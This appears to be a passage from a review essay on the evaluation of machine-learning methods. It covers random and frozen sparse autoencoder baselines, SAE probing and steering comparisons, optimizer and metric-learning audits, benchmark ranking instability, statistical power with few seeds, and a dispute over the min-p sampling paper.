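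| Soft-frozen decoder | The same directions, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values | The encoder, and the directions within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The direction each latent responds to | The activation thresholds and the decoder |

They trained the baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order and with the same hyperparameters. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160 and averaged over three seeds:

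| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50.

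Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Their summary uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Their significance tests, which cover three layers in two language models, favour the trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three seeds per SAE, these tests could also have missed real differences.

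Some of the gaps are larger than they look. With five latents, the best baseline's classifiers made about a third more errors than the trained SAE's (20.3% versus 15.1%). The RAVEL score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first test and pass the second, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only a little better than no edit. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there are uninformative.

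The soft-frozen decoder did match the trained SAE on RAVEL, but its directions are less random than its name suggests. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction $w_0$, and $f$ is a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can turn the latent to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f,$$

which also has length 1. Its similarity to $w_0$ is 0.8, so the limit allows it, and its similarity to $f$ is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of any latent starting within 0.8 of a given feature. That is correct, but a latent can learn much of a feature without pointing straight at it. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still permits a similarity of 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681.

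The two frozen-decoder baselines are also a weak test for probing and automated interpretability, because both scores depend on the encoder, which can still learn. Chanin showed this dependence by shuffling decoder directions. The frozen-encoder baseline is a more relevant comparison for these metrics. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its probing score with one latent was 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE.

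Even so, 0.638 is far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. This is another best-of-many effect, because the test picks the most useful latent from more than 70,000, and some random directions will separate any two groups of texts fairly well. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above guessing, and a random encoder scored 0.14 above guessing. Much of a probing score therefore comes from having a large dictionary to choose from, and the differences between SAE variants fall within the remainder.

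If a random SAE and a trained one get the same score, that score isn't evidence that the trained SAE learned anything. The trained SAE may still have learned something that the metric can't detect. Korznikov and colleagues therefore describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new architecture train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each metric. Each SAE took them about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so most teams could do this.

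They also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. A feature counted as found if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3), while TopK found 99.9%. With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. So an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding most of the features.

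The ranking of the architectures is less trustworthy. TopK and BatchTopK are so similar that a gap between 99.9% and 0.1% may come from the training settings. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU on the same benchmark. The results could disagree because Korznikov and colleagues reused the hyperparameters from their own artificial data, or because they measured similarity differently.

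### SAEs trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then on versions of the same models with random weights. One version kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), another randomized those too, and a third used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, which removed any connection between the text and the activations.

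A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in a text. For the largest model, the scores were similar whether the weights were trained or random, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider for small models. Reconstruction quality was also similar for trained and random weights in many settings.

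A random network can get good scores because its activations still carry information about the input token. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, even if the language model has learned nothing about the word's meaning. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over tokens. Latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

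So the SAEs found different things in trained and random models, but the interpretability score didn't reflect the difference. Matching scores in this experiment don't mean that the SAE failed, because it may have described the random network correctly. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga similarly argues that the result more likely reflects the poor state of automated interpretability. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess models in which trained models gave clearly better results than random ones.

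### Probing for known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs should improve performance on a real task if they find the concepts a language model uses. They chose probing, which researchers can also do directly on the model's activations. An SAE computes its latents from those activations, so it can't add information. It might still help when training data are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to fit irrelevant patterns.

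The team collected 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. To build an SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, then trained logistic regression on them. They evaluated classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

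To avoid favouring SAEs through selection, the researchers imitated a practitioner choosing among several tools. For each data set, they tuned five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, trying ten hyperparameter settings for each. They picked the classifier with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes among the choices. If SAE probes were useful, adding them should have raised the average test AUC.

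Under noisy labels or a shift in the data, validation scores are a poor guide to test performance, so there they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. The table shows the results:

| Condition | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: balanced data, up to 1,024 training examples | Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
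| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test texts changed, for example into another language (8 data sets) | Logistic regression usually better |

Under standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 data sets. Under the harder conditions it did so on up to 40, but the average test score still didn't improve. Someone who looked only at those 40 could easily have concluded that SAEs help.

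If anything, the design favoured SAEs. The team chose which SAEs to use by their average test scores, which tilted the results slightly in SAEs' favour. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped invent Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, so they had little reason to want a negative result. On the other hand, the main experiments used only each text's last-token activations, and the SAE probes could use at most 128 latents.

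Irrelevant latents explain some of the failures on shifted data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the shifted version used other languages. The probe used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another.

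In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE latents were better for sparse probing than single channels of the residual stream (the individual numbers in the model's activations). This is compatible with ordinary logistic regression doing better still, because SAEBench let each classifier use only a few numbers, while logistic regression can combine all the activations. Someone who needs to know what a classifier relies on might accept lower accuracy in exchange for a readable latent.

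In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to how well SAEs do on useful tasks. Newer architectures have improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but this could leave SAEs no closer to beating logistic regression.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task. They tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which needed little compute. The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" because of this and parallel work.

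This was a large change, since the Google DeepMind team's two main goals in an earlier progress update had been scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later described a broader move towards work that researchers can test on objective safety-related tasks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both negative studies, so the two are not fully independent. The change in priorities is also weaker evidence than the experiments, because it reflects the team's view of how best to spend its time.

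### Steering towards a named concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with a wider range of methods on detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, it took 500 concepts from published labels for the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs. A language model wrote training examples that contained each concept, and the methods that needed labelled data learned from 144 examples per concept, half of them without the concept.

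For the steering test, the models answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed them towards the concept. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 in the same way as in Wang and colleagues' steering study. The team tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, choosing the best on half of the instructions and testing it on the other half. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

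| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describes the concept to a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes the model on texts with the concept | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
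| SAE, chosen by label | Uses the latent with the matching published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, chosen on data | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Trains a classifier on how often each word appears | 0.914 | – |

For detection, the main problem was finding the right latent. Choosing it from the training examples closed 90% of the gap between the SAE and the difference in means. But the SAE then did only about as well as counting words, so this test may be too easy to show what a good set of latents can do.

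Choosing latents this way did not help with steering. The linear probe came close to the top on detection but steered worse than the SAE, so good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE on steering. The team invented ReFT-r1, so its result needs an independent test, but the comparison between SAEs and prompting doesn't depend on it.

Wu and colleagues concede that poor labels account for some of the SAEs' weakness. Automatic labelling tends to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the test measures how well the SAE steers towards something its latent doesn't represent.

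Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation with better labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic, and checked how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but remained below prompting. They tuned their method on one layer and some of the forums, and it also worked on a second layer not used for tuning.

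The comparison with LoRA is not like for like, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running it on their own concepts. Their concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's. Choosing the 50 best pairs also favours the SAE, because AxBench sampled its concepts without checking whether a latent represented them well. They also tuned the SAE more, testing 20 steering strengths per latent on about 15 instructions, compared with 14 strengths and 5 instructions in AxBench.

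Even with these advantages for the SAE, the study suggests that the dictionary alone doesn't explain the poor AxBench scores. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with randomly chosen latents and the latents' published labels, they got scores similar to those in AxBench. The improvement therefore came from choosing and labelling latents differently. Better selection also improved steering in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. A new LoRA run on the Stack Exchange concepts is needed to show whether SAEs have caught up with LoRA.

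### Discovering unknown concepts

SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows the relevant concept beforehand, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They point out that the tests of detection and steering begin with a named concept, which researchers can collect examples of or put in a prompt. Researchers can't do this when they want to learn, for example, what makes people click on a headline, because the concept is what they are trying to find.

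Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, such as news headlines.
2. Select the latents whose activations predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe what each selected latent responds to. Each description becomes a hypothesis about what affects the outcome.

Using the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the baselines, which included topic modelling, prompting a language model, and using the embeddings without an SAE. Human raters also found the SAE hypotheses more helpful. Errors in the latents matter less for generating hypotheses than for detecting concepts. A latent that misses half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector of surprise, but it could still lead researchers to the hypothesis that surprise attracts readers. They could then test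 this without the SAE by labelling the headlines directly.

Peng and colleagues also cite work on how language models produce their answers. In one example, a model had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Changing the activations supported this. The researchers used methods closely related to SAEs. The example shows that such latents can lead to a discovery, but not that another method would have missed it.

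The evidence for an advantage in discovery is still limited. Movva helped develop the hypothesis method, so the favourable comparison comes partly from its inventors. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could help find misleading patterns in data sets and identify poor-quality data, two tasks that involve discovery. SAEs looked promising at first, but improved baselines gave similar results.

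SAEs have also done well with some known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which SAEs beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (text-search patterns used in programming) when labelled data were scarce. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may become competitive on such tasks, so whether a task starts with a named concept only roughly predicts whether an SAE will help.

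None of the comparisons they describe for hypothesis generation includes a random SAE. This matters because latents that respond to single words, like those Heap and colleagues found in random language models, might be enough to predict which headlines people click on. Repeating the experiment with frozen SAEs would show how much the method depends on learned features. Also running it with several trained variants would test whether those that rank higher on SAEBench produce better hypotheses.

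## What do the audits show about the multiplication of variants?

Some auditors argue that their fields should stop producing small variants, a stronger claim than that the published gains were too large. Schmidt and colleagues write that "there are now enough optimizers". In their experiments, switching optimizers changed the scores about as much as re-tuning a single optimizer or re-running it with new seeds. They therefore doubt that another method close to the existing ones would teach much, and warn that the field is "in danger of being drowned by noise". They would rather see structurally new ideas, methods for particular kinds of problem, and optimizers that tune themselves during training.

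Crowding also makes each new method harder to judge. Schmidt and colleagues point out that even the inventor of an optimizer can't be expected to compare it with all the others. With 100 methods there are 4,950 pairs, and the next method adds another 100. Inventors have to choose a few rivals and can easily miss the strongest. Musgrave et al. noticed that papers on metric learning consistently left out the losses developed for face verification, although these losses aren't specific to faces. Two of them, CosFace and ArcFace, had the highest Recall@1 on Cars196 and SOP in the 2020 audit.

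### If the gain disappears, is the explanation wrong?

Papers usually explain why a new method works better. If the gain turns out not to exist, that explanation must be invalid too, as Musgrave et al. argue, but the mechanism it describes may still be real. PiSSA, a LoRA variant, starts training at a point where the loss has much greater curvature, yet it scores about the same as LoRA once both have suitable learning rates. Nesting in Matryoshka SAEs sharply reduces absorption but slightly worsens reconstruction. A mechanism can work as described without raising the score, because the problem it solves may not be what limits the score, or because tuning the baseline may solve the same problem.

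Methods can also remain useful when the theory published with them is doubtful or wrong, as batch normalization and Adam have. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) discusses batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using statistics from the current batch. Its inventors said that it improves training by reducing "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of hidden activations during training. They never specified how to measure that change, and later work suggests that the explanation may be wrong, but other papers have repeated it as fact. The paper that introduced Adam included a convergence theorem whose proof later turned out to be incorrect.

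The change a new method is known for sometimes accounts for only part of its gain. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 surveys of evaluation problems, describes a case in reinforcement learning. PPO, a popular training method, seemed much better than its predecessor, TRPO, but PPO's code also included refinements such as reward scaling and better starting weights. Adding these refinements helped more than switching from TRPO to PPO, although PPO still did better when both methods had them or both lacked them.

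Comparing final scores therefore can't confirm or refute a mechanism. Researchers have to measure the mechanism directly, as Bussmann and colleagues did with absorption, and then check whether changing it alone changes the score.

### Why do researchers produce so many small variants?

Lipton and Steinhardt write that peer review in machine learning "places a premium on technical novelty". An improvement from better tuning or data preparation looks less novel than a new architecture, so researchers have a reason to emphasize the architecture. Many papers also propose several changes at once but leave out the experiments that would show which ones were necessary. Presenting several changes together can give the impression that the team did more work.

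In a proposal for changing how the field publishes research, Nakkiran and Belkin add that reviewers often undervalue experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve a practical application, a description that fits many audits. Some audits have still appeared at leading conferences, including the optimizer audit by Schmidt and colleagues and the GAN audit by Lucic and colleagues. But a new variant that beats its baselines usually takes much less computing than an audit and has a more obvious claim to novelty.

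Small variants also have a technical advantage. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers often copy a leading model's code and hyperparameters, and sometimes start from its trained weights. A small change to that model benefits from all the earlier tuning, so it is competitive almost immediately. A very different method lacks that tuning and may need years of work to catch up. Dehghani and colleagues worry that this makes research too incremental.

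Most of the evidence about incentives is testimony from people who work in the field. Lipton and Steinhardt call their account of the causes speculation. They chose their examples mainly from the work of established researchers, including themselves, to avoid singling out students. The examples show that these problems occur, but not how often.

### Better on which tasks?

Liao and colleagues divide evaluation problems into two groups. Problems of internal validity, such as poorly tuned baselines and inconsistent implementations, can make a comparison unsound on the benchmark itself. Problems of external validity mean that the result may not hold for other data or for the practical task the benchmark represents.

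Audits mostly fix problems of internal validity. One of these problems, overfitting to reused test sets, may be less serious than it seems. Liao and colleagues cite studies that found little or no overfitting on popular test sets, even after a decade of reuse, including ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and those from more than 100 classification contests on the competition site Kaggle. These studies mostly concern classification, so they don't show how much test-set feedback inflated scores in metric learning, but they suggest that weak baselines are often the bigger worry.

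External validity is harder to fix, because an audit usually keeps the field's standard data sets. Liao and colleagues examined a random sample of 103 benchmarking papers from four major conferences. The papers used 4.1 data sets on average, and over 65% used three or fewer. Success on a few data sets may not carry over to others. For example, models with higher accuracy on ImageNet were not likely to do better at classifying chest X-rays.

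Dehghani and colleagues show how much the choice of tasks can affect which models rank highest. They used scores on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, for more than 55 models from Narang and colleagues' audit of Transformer modifications. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different top-three rankings.

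Many of these models were similar, so some of the changes in order probably come from noise between near-ties. Noise is a less likely explanation for Dehghani and colleagues' results on VTAB, a set of 19 vision tasks, because the 32 models differed widely in architecture, size and training data. The rankings on individual tasks had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and some correlations were negative. On Long Range Arena, a test of Transformers designed for long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list.

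New variants can even change the order of older methods. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks vote for models. If the benchmark combines rankings instead of scores, adding an irrelevant model can affect the result. Suppose that method A beats method B on two tasks and loses on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now B's inventors publish C and D, two slightly worse variants of B:

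| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now ranks first, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed, because C and D pushed A from second to fourth place on the third task. Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but then tasks with a wide range of scores can dominate the result.

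One response is to choose the tasks more systematically. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) looks for small sets of tasks that preserve the ranking from a larger collection. Comparisons on a smaller set take less compute, but they will also reproduce any bias in the larger collection.

### The case for variation

In the lecture slides *Reality Checks*, Cho defends leaderboard competition and credits it with much of the progress in machine learning. In Cho's ideal version, a research community agrees on a few tasks, and each team proposes an improvement, tunes it carefully on validation data and only then tests it. Most proposals may fail, but the community can keep the ones that work. By this argument, a crowded family is useful as long as researchers can pick out the real improvements.

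A rough calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose researchers propose 100 variants, of which two are real improvements. The table uses the approximate error rates that Bouthillier and colleagues found for single runs (10% false alarms, 75% of real improvements missed) and for their paired test (5% and 30%):

| How researchers select | Real improvements accepted | False ones accepted | Share that are real |
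|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 0.5 | 9.8 | 5% |
| Paired runs | 1.4 | 4.9 | 22% |
| Paired runs, then an independent repeat | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

With single runs, nearly all the accepted variants are useless, and researchers will probably miss both of the good ones. With a careful test and an independent repeat, most of the accepted variants are real improvements. The number of variants is the same in every row, so the calculation supports better selection more than fewer variants. But it leaves out the resources spent on the failures, and it assumes that someone will do the independent repeat.

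Small changes can also add up. Liao and colleagues describe minor training and design tricks that together raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by four percentage points, enough to overtake newer and supposedly better networks. Few of these tricks would have made an impressive paper alone. Not every published improvement can be combined this way, since some of the additions tested in StudioGAN made StyleGAN2 worse.

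A variant may also be worth having even if its best score is no higher. Schmidt and colleagues found that Adam and several of its relatives often worked well with their default settings, while any well-tuned rival could beat untuned SGD. Someone with no time for tuning would benefit from good defaults even if all the optimizers were equally good after tuning. Other variants run faster, use less memory or fail less often. Audits that compare only peak scores will miss these advantages. The benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* is designed to reward methods that are easier to tune.

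Audits can also miss a good method by not including it or by not testing it where it does well. Schmidt and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for GANs or reinforcement learning, or when memory is limited. Muon appeared after their study and now has better evidence than most of the optimizers they tested. This is a reason to keep looking for new optimizers, but a weak defence of small variants, because Muon differs from Adam more than most published optimizers do.

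### What can ten seeds detect?

Audits often report "no significant difference" between two methods, but one method may still be better, and the study may have been too small to detect the difference.

Suppose that auditors train two methods with ten seeds each, and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$. They compare the averages with an ordinary $t$-test at the 5% level. The smallest true difference that they would detect 80% of the time is about

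$$\delta \approx (2.10 + 0.86) \times s \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{10}} \approx 1.3\,s$$

Multiplying by the square root converts the standard deviation of single runs into the standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages. The observed difference must be at least 2.10 standard errors to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, only about half of studies would find a significant result. Adding 0.86 standard errors to the true difference raises that share to 80%.

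If $s$ is one percentage point, such a study will usually detect a true difference of 1.3 points, but it will detect one of half a point only about 18% of the time. Auditors who compare 14 rivals with one baseline and divide the 5% significance level by 14, the simplest correction for multiple tests, will usually detect a true difference only if it is at least about $1.9\,s$.

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many seeds, and detecting a gain of $0.2\,s$ would take nearly 400 seeds per method. Variants with small gains are therefore the hardest to test, both for their inventors and for auditors who want to show that they don't work.

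In the metric-learning audit, for example, CosFace had an average MAP@R of 26.70 over ten runs on CUB200, and the contrastive loss had 26.53. Musgrave et al. report 95% confidence intervals of ±0.23 and ±0.29, which imply a standard deviation of about 0.37 points between runs. With ten runs each, they could therefore usually detect a difference of about 0.5 points. CosFace's lead is 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to a gain of half a point. They rule out anything close to the large gains reported in the literature, at least for this data set and these settings.

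To show that two methods are practically equal, auditors should decide beforehand how small a difference would not matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If $s$ is one point and the limit is half a point, ten seeds are never enough, because the 95% interval extends about 0.94 points in each direction. Even if the two averages were identical, each method would need at least 32 seeds. These calculations assume that only the seed varies, so they leave out the uncertainty added by luck in tuning and the choice of data sets.

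An audit can refute a claim of a large gain with only a few random seeds, but showing that a whole family of variants is interchangeable takes much more work. The results from Schmidt and colleagues are good evidence that the popular optimizers do not differ greatly on small problems, but weaker evidence that all further work on similar optimizers is useless.

### Are sparse autoencoder variants "normal science"?

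The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gives a more general defence of small steps in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He describes "normal science" as the work of researchers who share a model of good research and don't question its foundations. They solve puzzles, and largely agree on which ones are worth solving and what counts as a solution. Kuhn argues that a mature science makes most of its progress through this narrow work. It also helps researchers find where the shared model fails, because their precise expectations let them notice when a result doesn't fit.

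Optimizer research fits this description fairly well. Researchers generally agree that reaching a lower loss with the same resources is an improvement. They disagree about tuning, batch sizes and whether to count steps or hours, but better experiments can often settle these disagreements.

SAE research resembles normal science in some ways. Researchers share a basic method, and many variants address a recognized puzzle. For example, Gated SAEs reduce shrinkage and Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption. Chanin describes progress on architectures as a series of small comparisons, in which researchers change the sparsity penalty or the activation function, test the result with proxy metrics and build on the winner. These steps can add up to real progress if the metrics rank SAEs reliably.

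The argument against calling it normal science is that researchers don't agree on what counts as a solution. Chanin advises against using two of SAEBench's metrics, and Zhang and Wang want to judge dictionaries by a different set of criteria. Results can conflict even within one type of test. When Chanin ranked four similar Matryoshka SAEs by the original sparse probing benchmark, the rankings for one latent and for ten had a correlation of −0.4. Four SAEs are too few to estimate a correlation well, but researchers who compare small variants often have no more. Kuhn associates open disputes about standards with fields that don't yet have a shared model, or whose model is in crisis.

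The right answer probably depends on the puzzle. Researchers can measure shrinkage and dead latents fairly directly, so a variant that reduces them has solved a definite problem. Absorption is harder to measure, but Matryoshka's large effect on it is probably real too. But the claim that one variant is a better SAE overall depends on the disputed standard, and a new variant with a slightly higher average on SAEBench adds little to that argument. Work on the metrics, or on tasks with a clear outcome, would help more.

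### Have researchers changed their practice?

A few later papers on metric learning use the 2020 protocol, although one of them reported in 2024 that most papers still tuned on the test set. Schmidt and colleagues published their training runs so that inventors of new optimizers could compare against well-tuned baselines without repeating all the work. Teams in AlgoPerf's main contest must submit a hyperparameter search space, which addresses a weakness of the earlier comparisons. Teams in the second contest submit none, because it allows no tuning outside the timed run. According to Chanin, the sae-probes test was added to SAEBench after SAEBench's original publication and is based on the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

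These examples show that audits can lead to better tools, but not how many researchers use those tools. Measuring that would require sampling papers from before and after an audit and checking how their baselines were tuned.

Correcting an individual paper can be difficult. Schaeffer (2026) describes a dispute over min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next token that excludes tokens much less likely than the top candidate. The min-p paper claimed that min-p outperformed other sampling methods across benchmarks and temperatures (settings that control randomness). Schaeffer and colleagues compared four sampling methods on the math benchmark GSM8K, using nine models, 31 temperatures, six hyperparameter settings per method and three seeds. The experiments took about 6,000 hours on A100 GPUs. When each method had the same tuning budget, all four performed about equally well.

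By Schaeffer's account, the team met twice with min-p's inventors, who added omitted data and withdrew their figures on how many people used the method, but left the paper's central claims unchanged. The team then contacted the ICLR 2025 program chairs, who told them to post a comment on the public review site. If this one side's account is accurate, anyone who reads the paper without the comments will still find those claims.
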